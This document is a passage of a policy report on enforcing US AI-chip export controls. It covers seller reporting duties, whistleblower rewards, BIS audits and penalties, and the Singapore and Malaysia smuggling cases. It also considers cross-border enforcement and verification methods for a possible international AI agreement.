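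A seller may be more afraid of BIS, because officials who receive a report about a suspicious reseller today may ask why the seller shipped it 100 servers last month. The rule could provide that a prompt report does not by itself prove that the company had "knowledge" earlier. The protection should cover reporting, including honest mistakes, but not an earlier violation that BIS can prove from other evidence. A company that invents a suspicion to damage a rival's customer should get no protection.

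### Penalties and the British model

Britain's offence of failure to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025, rewards prevention more directly. A large organisation commits the offence if an employee, agent or other person acting for it commits fraud for its benefit. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Otherwise it faces an unlimited fine. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

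Under US law, by contrast, good procedures may reduce a company's penalty for an employee's crime but are not a defence. A similar American offence of failing to prevent diversion would give a company a stronger reason to let its compliance staff stop a co-founder's order. It would also make the periodic report useful to the company, which could use its record of refusals, site checks and resolved alarms to show that its procedures were real.

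The British model covers people who act for the company, which usually excludes independent customers. It would therefore apply to the conduct that prosecutors allege against Liaw and Chang, but not to an outside front company that deceived an honest seller. Companies may also adopt detailed compliance procedures on paper and not follow them. Large fraud cases take years to reach court, so the first 15 months provide little evidence of how strictly British judges will interpret "reasonable".

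The defence would work best for sellers that failed to detect a diversion. A seller with reasonable procedures would pay no fine if a front company deceived it, which would remove most of the incentive to report everyone. A seller that ignored a fixed trigger would pay a moderate fine that rose with each week of delay. A seller that knowingly hid a diversion or falsified a report would face the full export penalties.

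### Rewards for whistleblowers

A reporting duty will not make a dishonest manager report himself, but a colleague or a warehouse worker might report him. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) examines paying whistleblowers from fines and recovered assets, in the context of banks with severe and long-running failures.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create such a programme at BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Representative Tom Kean's office had announced a companion bill in the House in December 2025. The Senate's version was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense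 bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three chip bills in the December defence package, and the Act is not among them. It was apparently still waiting in the House on 9 December, unless lawmakers added its terms to the package under another heading.

The Senate text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would let Commerce pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the fine it collects. If BIS fined the seller of the Johor order $35 million, the award would be between $3.5 million and $10.5 million. Foreigners could claim awards, which matters because much of the evidence is in warehouses in Southeast Asia. People could report anonymously, though Commerce could require their names before paying. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, would have to open an investigation. It could bar anyone who repeatedly sent reports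 that were not credible.

An employer that punished a whistleblower could have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages, plus legal costs. But the whistleblower would have to sue in a US court, so these protections would be of little help to a warehouse worker with a Thai employer.

A more serious flaw is that the bill's award clause covers only fines, although the bill says the programme should reward information that leads to fines or forfeited property. A worker whose tip led agents to seize $50 million of servers from a shell company with no money to pay a fine might therefore receive nothing. Smuggling cases are likely to end this way quite often, so the House should extend awards to the value of seized goods.

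The bill also generally denies rewards for information that people obtained through compliance or internal-audit work. They could still claim one if, for example, they had told a supervisor or a senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier, or reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. The 120-day wait gives the company a chance to act first, but it is long when servers can leave the country in an afternoon. Staff could still report at once if they were willing to give up the reward.

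BIS could probably handle the volume of tips, at least at first. FinCEN evaluated only 198 new whistleblower tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, but it has not yet finished its rules on awards, and large awards could attract many more. Tips would also provide evidence of managers' conduct that no location check can reveal, such as a message naming the real customer.

### Checking the reports

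BIS would need ways to check reports without relying on the companies that write them. It could compare incident reports with the landmark operator's records to find silent chips that nobody had reported. It could also compare a seller's chip count with the register and reopen a random sample of alarms that the seller had marked as resolved. If a company reported that it had found 1,850 chips, an auditor could ask for signed replies from 59 randomly chosen ones. If 5% of the chips were still missing, that sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

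BIS could test sellers directly by arranging false alarms. It could ask a few trustworthy owners to switch off some servers without warning the seller, then measure how long the seller took to notice and record what it did next. This would show whether the seller's stated response times were realistic. The Italian results suggest that such scrutiny could improve reporting even at companies that had done nothing wrong.

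BIS should also tell companies what happened to their reports, as far as an investigation allows. A compliance officer who never hears back cannot learn which reports were useful, and will find it harder to justify refusing profitable orders.

### An illustrative reporting duty

The table combines the strongest parts into an illustrative design. It is not a proposal before Congress, and its numbers would need to be tested in a trial.

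| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Chip designers, server builders, distributors, resellers, freight companies and data-centre operators, each on what it learns directly |
| Register | A BIS-certified third party records every newly exported chip and each later sale |
| Fixed trigger | The register operator alerts BIS and the seller after a chip has been silent for 14 days without a registered reason |
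| Judgement-based trigger | Credible information about a wrong place, a changed user or tampering |
| Deadline | A call the same day if goods are moving; otherwise a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days, after a second check |
| Periodic report | Twice a year, with the five figures above; companies that handle fewer than 100 chips a year are exempt |
| Confidentiality | No warning to the customer; compliance staff at registered sellers may share facts |
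| Protection | No liability to the customer for an honest report, and no presumption of earlier knowledge |
| Penalties | None for a missed diversion if procedures were reasonable; moderate for late reports; full export penalties for hiding or falsifying |
| Whistleblowers | 10% to 30% of fines collected and of the value of seized goods |
| Checks by BIS | Random audits, comparison with landmark records and planted alarms |

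In the Johor case, the 80 servers would never respond to a landmark server. Two weeks after the registered delivery date, the register operator would alert BIS and the server builder. The builder would send its short notice and ask the reseller to switch on a few machines during a video call. The reseller might refuse, saying they were in storage. The builder would then withhold spare parts and file a full report naming the broker and the freight company, and two other builders with orders for the same site would see the shared facts. The 80 servers might already be in Shenzhen, but the builders would have good reason to stop the next 200 from shipping.

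## Enforcing the rules in other countries

A complete report on the 80 missing servers would reach BIS in Washington, but the reseller is in Kuala Lumpur, the company that paid is in Hong Kong and the servers may be in Shenzhen. BIS can write rules that apply in all three places, but US authorities need another government's help to collect records or have anyone arrested there.

### How US law reaches a foreign reseller

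US export controls apply to the product wherever it goes, so an AI chip remains subject to the EAR after any number of resales abroad. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule on data centres binds whoever holds the chips, even a company that had no part in the original sale. The rule also removes the *de minimis* exemption, which can exclude a foreign-made product from the EAR if it contains only a small share of controlled American content. A Malaysian firm therefore cannot escape the data-centre control by building H200s into its own machine.

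US authorities and companies have several ways to act against a foreign reseller:

| Tool | Who uses it | Effect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | BIS | A fine, without a criminal trial | The reseller has no assets in the United States and does not pay |
| Entity List | A committee of US departments | Sellers need a licence to supply the company, which BIS usually refuses | The owners order through a new company |
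| Indictment | The Justice Department | Criminal charges, and a risk of arrest when travelling | The defendant stays in a safe country |
| Extradition | The Justice Department and the host country's courts | The defendant stands trial in the United States | No treaty, or the conduct is not a crime in the host country |
| Cutting off supply | Nvidia and the server builders | No new machines, parts or support | Another reseller supplies the buyer |

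Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but arrests depend on the Justice Department. Blacklisting is also quick in principle, because it does not require proof of a crime. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason given, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The rule contains no finding that any diversion took place. Under the listing, exporting anything subject to the EAR to these companies requires a license, and applications face a presumption of denial.

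The listing came 17 months after BIS inspected Megaspeed. It blocks future purchases but does not recover any servers. It would not automatically cover a new subsidiary, because BIS has suspended its Affiliates Rule until January 2027. The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia partly fills this gap, since a new company in Singapore would need a licence for AI chips anyway.

### Extradition and inspections

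The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but not with China. Even with a treaty, the host country's courts normally require the conduct to be a crime under their own law too, a condition called dual criminality. A reseller could argue that breaking an American export rule is not a crime in Singapore.

The United States sought to extradite Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei finance chief whom Canadian police arrested in 2018, for allegedly misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada did not have matching sanctions, but in 2020 a Canadian judge let the case continue because deceiving a bank is fraud in Canada too. Meng returned to China in 2021 after a deal with US prosecutors and never stood trial in the United States. An extradition request for a chip smuggler is therefore stronger if it emphasises the lies told to the seller, but it can still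 take years.

Inspections also need cooperation, because BIS officers have no police powers abroad and cannot force their way into a warehouse even with the host government's consent. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. This gives governments a reason to agree, but smugglers can empty a warehouse long before the 120 days have passed.

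The Bureau of Industry and Security has also begun to threaten governments that tolerate evasion. In its November rule, it said it would watch for them and consider restricting imports from their countries, requiring more licences for chips or downgrading the countries' status under US export controls. These threats could persuade a government that has been ignoring smuggling to act, but they are less useful against one that is already investigating and lacks evidence, as Singapore says it was.

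### Singapore's fraud prosecution

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. Its main chip case concerns servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The police began investigating after an anonymous tip, not a request from another government, and first charged three men in February 2025.

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the prosecution centres on three related companies known as the Aperia Group. Its chief executive Alan Wei, finance chief Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon allegedly conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that another firm, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers and lease them out, and pretended to be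 one of that firm's employees.

Prosecutors extended the case in November 2026 to people who allegedly received the servers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), he is accused of consenting to money laundering by the two companies.

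| | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Charged | Five people and six companies |
| Main allegations | Fraud by false representation, fraudulent trading and money laundering |
| Maximum prison terms | 20 years for each fraud offence; 10 years for each of Shi's charges |
| Value | About US$390 million, according to prosecutors in March 2025 |
| Assets held | A house worth about S$55 million, which the owner may not sell, and about S$1 million in bank funds |
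| Outcome | Charges pending; the allegations remain unproven |

The value is plausible. If the 917 servers were eight-chip machines costing $300,000 to $500,000 each, they would have cost $275 million to $460 million in total. Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that Wei allegedly used more than S$38 million of the proceeds to buy the house. Freezing such an asset can hurt a smuggler more than an American fine that nobody in Singapore will collect.

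Fraud law has a practical advantage here because prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied about the end user, but not that the servers reached China. However, it applies only if somebody lied. If a Singaporean reseller bought servers without making any promise about their use and then sent them to China, it could break US law without committing fraud in Singapore.

### How the Megaspeed investigation stalled

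Singapore's other investigation has produced no charges against Megaspeed. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that police and customs officers began investigating the company in February 2025. To check the declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia, the officers needed records from the country that had supplied the servers and from the places where the servers ended up.

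Singapore first learned of the US government's interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a voluntary inspection at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. In July the police told US officials that Super Micro was giving them only limited cooperation and asked for help. According to the ministry, the police repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September but received little help.

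In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back to Singapore. She left that day. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

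This is one government's account, published when US politicians were criticising Singapore. Super Micro disputes part of it and says it cooperated, according to Prior (2026), in *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ*. US prosecutors may also have had a good reason not to share evidence earlier. They charged Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026, only weeks after Huang left Singapore, and sharing it sooner could have alerted suspects. US law also restricts sharing grand jury evidence. Even so, the two governments investigated the same company for months without combining what they knew.

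Singapore and the United States have since started to talk more. Senior officials discussed the Megaspeed case in Washington on 12 and 13 November, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, then said that both sides would keep communicating, as AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reported. On 24 November, The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reported that the two countries were setting up a mechanism to help enforce US chip controls. The mechanism would help most if it let Singapore's police obtain a US supplier's records within days or weeks.

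### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore by making some unauthorised chip shipments an offence under its own law. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export US-origin high-performance AI chips or move them through Malaysia. The ministry relied on the Act's catch-all clause, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Under this clause, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

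If the Johor reseller sent 80 servers to Shenzhen without a permit, Malaysian officers could investigate without having to enforce an American rule. The permit requirement could also help with extradition, because the same shipment might now be an offence in both countries. Thirty days is long enough for Malaysian officials to ask BIS about a buyer.

The notice requirement relies on smugglers to report their own shipments, which they have no reason to do. Customs officers would have to find servers packed in unmarked boxes or shipped under false paperwork. The term "US origin" may also cause disputes, because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. The permit covers only shipments abroad, so it does not stop a reseller from handing servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary inside Malaysia.

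No well-publicised prosecution has tested the rule. The shipments in Singapore's fraud case and the spring 2025 shipments in the Super Micro case took place before the rule existed, so neither case is evidence of how well it works. BIS evidently did not consider the rule sufficient, since 16 months later it included Malaysia among the five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion.

### Taiwan, Thailand, Europe and the Gulf

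Taiwan has its own list of foreign organisations, and its exporters need a licence to supply them with strategic high-tech goods. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. This stops open sales to the two companies but not sales to a front company in Southeast Asia. A front company was the declared buyer of the Super Micro servers that allegedly passed through Taiwan.

Thailand's main trade-control law, from 2019, targets goods for weapons of mass destruction, so it would be hard to use against a Bangkok company that sent servers to a Chinese chatbot developer. Fraud or false customs declarations would probably be easier to prove, if the Thai authorities wanted to prosecute.

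The European Union controls dual-use exports through a common regulation and list, and it added some advanced computing chips to the list in November 2025. National authorities decide on licences and punish violations. Most listed goods can move freely between member states, so a smuggler can buy in one country and export from whichever has the weakest checks. Authorities can also require a licence for some unlisted goods, for example if they may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. This power would be harder to use against exports to an ordinary commercial data centre in China.

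The Gulf states matter because they are buying chips on a large scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. US officials had considerable leverage because both companies wanted many more chips later. They would have much less leverage over a front company that plans to disappear after one order.

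### Foreign data laws

Even when a company abroad is willing to answer BIS's questions, local law may restrict what it can send. European law limits the transfer abroad of personal data, which includes the names of a reseller's directors, a broker's messages and a data centre's access logs. A chip's serial number and the time it takes to reply to a landmark server carry less risk because they usually don't identify anyone.

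European law also makes a foreign authority's demand for personal data enforceable only under an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may still have other lawful grounds for sending the data. Under separate EU rules, cloud providers must guard against foreign government access to non-personal data that would conflict with European law. A cloud company in Frankfurt might therefore be free to report that 80 chips are missing but need legal advice before naming the employee who signed for them.

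Data-localisation laws can be stricter because they require certain records to stay in the country. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would require Commerce, when it proposes its rule, to clarify how the requirements apply in countries with localisation or privacy laws and to allow flexibility where those laws call for it. Commerce would also have to seek comments on how companies should share information securely.

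Commerce could, for example, let an auditor inspect the records in Malaysia and send BIS only the result. The auditor might certify that 120 of 200 serial numbers gave valid replies, without exporting any customer's name. But BIS would have to trust the auditor, and its investigators would still need the names to build a case. Too much flexibility would also give dishonest companies an excuse to withhold evidence.

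### China's objections

The conflict is most serious in China, where the law forbids organisations from giving foreign law-enforcement agencies data stored in the country without official approval. This could cause trouble even for lawful sales. Applicants for H200 licences have to list certain remote users, and if BIS later wanted logs from a data centre in Shanghai to check that list, the owner might need Beijing's permission to hand them over.

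Chinese officials have also treated tracking as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The agency pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips and to claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

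The agency published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and it had a motive to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Still, a Chinese hospital that bought an H20 legally might reasonably dislike having a US-approved server check its location. Limiting the checks to signed, timed replies would reduce the risk, though it might not change the Chinese government's position.

When the three chip bills entered the Senate's defence package in July 2026, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang told Chow that supply chains result from market forces and companies' choices, and accused Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. He was objecting to the controls as a whole, so a more private way of locating chips would not resolve his objection.

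Investigators usually cannot follow a case into China, because buying a restricted Nvidia chip is legal there and Chinese police have no obvious crime to investigate. US prosecutors can do little beyond naming and blacklisting a buyer unless the buyer travels or keeps assets abroad.

### Ways to make reporting work across borders

Sellers can use contracts to require much of what foreign law does not. A server builder could require a buyer to accept inspections, report resales within a week and impose the same terms on the next owner. BIS could make these terms a condition of the licence. A contract is enforceable in Malaysia even if its courts do not enforce American export rules. However, a court order against a front company with no assets achieves little.

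A deposit would help, though it might have to be very large. At the mark-ups that Epoch AI describes, a smuggler could make $35 million on the $70 million Johor order. Suppose the buyer loses its deposit only if the diversion is detected, and the chance of detection is 25%. The deposit would have to exceed $140 million, twice the price of the servers, to make the scheme unprofitable. If location checks raised the chance of detection to 95%, about $37 million would be enough, but that is still a heavy burden on an honest start-up.

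Mutual recognition would let a company report to its own government and have the report count in the United States too. Banking offers a partial precedent, since financial intelligence units in more than 170 jurisdictions can exchange information through a network called the Egmont Group. A Johor data centre might be more willing to report to Malaysia's trade ministry than to an American enforcement agency, and could do so in Malay under local privacy law. The system would work only if both governments agreed on what companies should report. Singapore might share a report of a false end-user statement but have no legal basis for sharing one about a resale that was lawful there.

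Shared registers are better at tracing chips that change hands. Each country could withhold customers' names and exchange only serial numbers, dates and whether a chip had passed its last check. In the Johor case, the Malaysian register would show 120 servers on site and the seller's would show 200. If the next owner of the other 80 was in a place that did not take part, the registers would not locate them, but they would show which company last had them.

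In a joint inspection, each side supplies what the other lacks. BIS can bring the seller's serial numbers and chip-testing equipment, while local police can search a warehouse and compel witnesses to attend. If BIS and Singapore's police had planned the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed together, they could have agreed which boxes to open and which records to secure. Malaysian officers would also have had to join, because the servers under investigation had gone to Malaysia.

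G42 has proposed an assurance framework for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries formed in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. The group includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Common standards could spare a company from proving the same facts to several governments. G42 has experience with security commitments, since Microsoft's 2024 investment in the company came with a binding agreement that the American and Emirati governments helped develop.

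G42 is also a large buyer that benefits if officials accept its assurances. Its framework would be much more convincing if an independent body tested the chips and members agreed to stop supplying a company that failed. It would probably work best for large, established data centres. A front company would not volunteer for it, so its main benefit would come from sellers treating refusal to join as a red flag.

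### From a report in Johor to a sanction

Suppose an employee of the Johor data centre notices that only 120 of the 200 servers ever arrived, and tells a manager.

| Step | What has to happen | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The operator tells the seller, BIS or Malaysia's trade ministry | It has no clear duty to report and may lose a tenant |
| 2. Assessment | BIS matches the report with the seller's serial numbers and asks for signed replies | The reseller claims that the servers are in storage |
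| 3. Inspection | Malaysia agrees to a visit, ideally with its own officers | Consent takes weeks, or replicas fill the warehouse |
| 4. Records | Investigators obtain the waybill, customs entries and bank transfers | The records are in three places, and Hong Kong does not help |
| 5. Supply | The server builders refuse new orders | The broker returns with another company |
| 6. Blacklisting | The US committee adds the reseller and its known partners to the Entity List | Officials wait so as not to alert suspects |
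| 7. Charges | Malaysia prosecutes the missing permit, or the United States indicts the organisers | Witnesses and messages are out of reach |
| 8. Punishment | A court convicts someone who is present, or seizes property | The organisers have moved to China |

The steps do not have to happen in this sequence. The server builders can refuse new orders within a day of the first report if someone tells them. Super Micro and Nvidia both stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before the US government blacklisted it.

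Collecting the records is probably the hardest part of enforcing the rules abroad. Malaysian authorities may hold the customs entry, a Hong Kong bank the payment history, and an American company the promise about who would use the hardware. Each document can look harmless on its own. Governments could save months by agreeing in advance on a contact for urgent cases, a standard request form, and a deadline of a few days for preserving records, even if handing them over took longer.

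Malaysia and the United States also need to decide which of them prosecutes. Malaysia would have the witnesses and could use its own permit rule, while the United States would have the seller's records and usually heavier penalties. If the organisers are in Malaysia, a local trial is likely to be quicker than extradition. US officials would have to share their evidence for a local trial to work, and Singapore has complained about a lack of such sharing.

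### What an international agreement on AI could use

Governments may one day agree to limit how they train or use the most powerful AI systems, and would then want to check one another's compliance. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test methods for doing this now. Signed replies, timed measurements and random samples work the same way whether they are used to enforce an American licence or a treaty. Inspectors would also gain experience dealing with replicas, missing records and uncooperative owners.

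The legal tools would carry over much less well. The EAR let the United States set rules for other countries because it controls the supply of chips. Countries that signed an agreement would expect to help set the rules and to inspect others as well as be inspected. The requirements in the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act do not apply to chips inside the United States, and China would be very unlikely to accept checks on its data centres while American ones were exempt. A neutral body would probably have to run the landmark servers and the register.

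An agreement without China could still cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimates put smuggled chips at about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China has roughly 9% of the total. The other 91% is in countries that could, in principle, accept common checks. But the agreement would not reveal what Chinese developers were training at home, and other governments might refuse to limit their own work without that information.

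Inspectors outside China could not make up for this, because they could show that a chip had left Malaysia but could not count the machines in Shanghai. Chinese chips would not be on the register either, and Huawei has no reason to build in a key that foreigners can check. Even if Beijing agreed to inspections, it would have to either declare hundreds of thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips or leave them out of its declaration. Negotiators might need to promise that owners who declared those chips would not face punishment under American rules.
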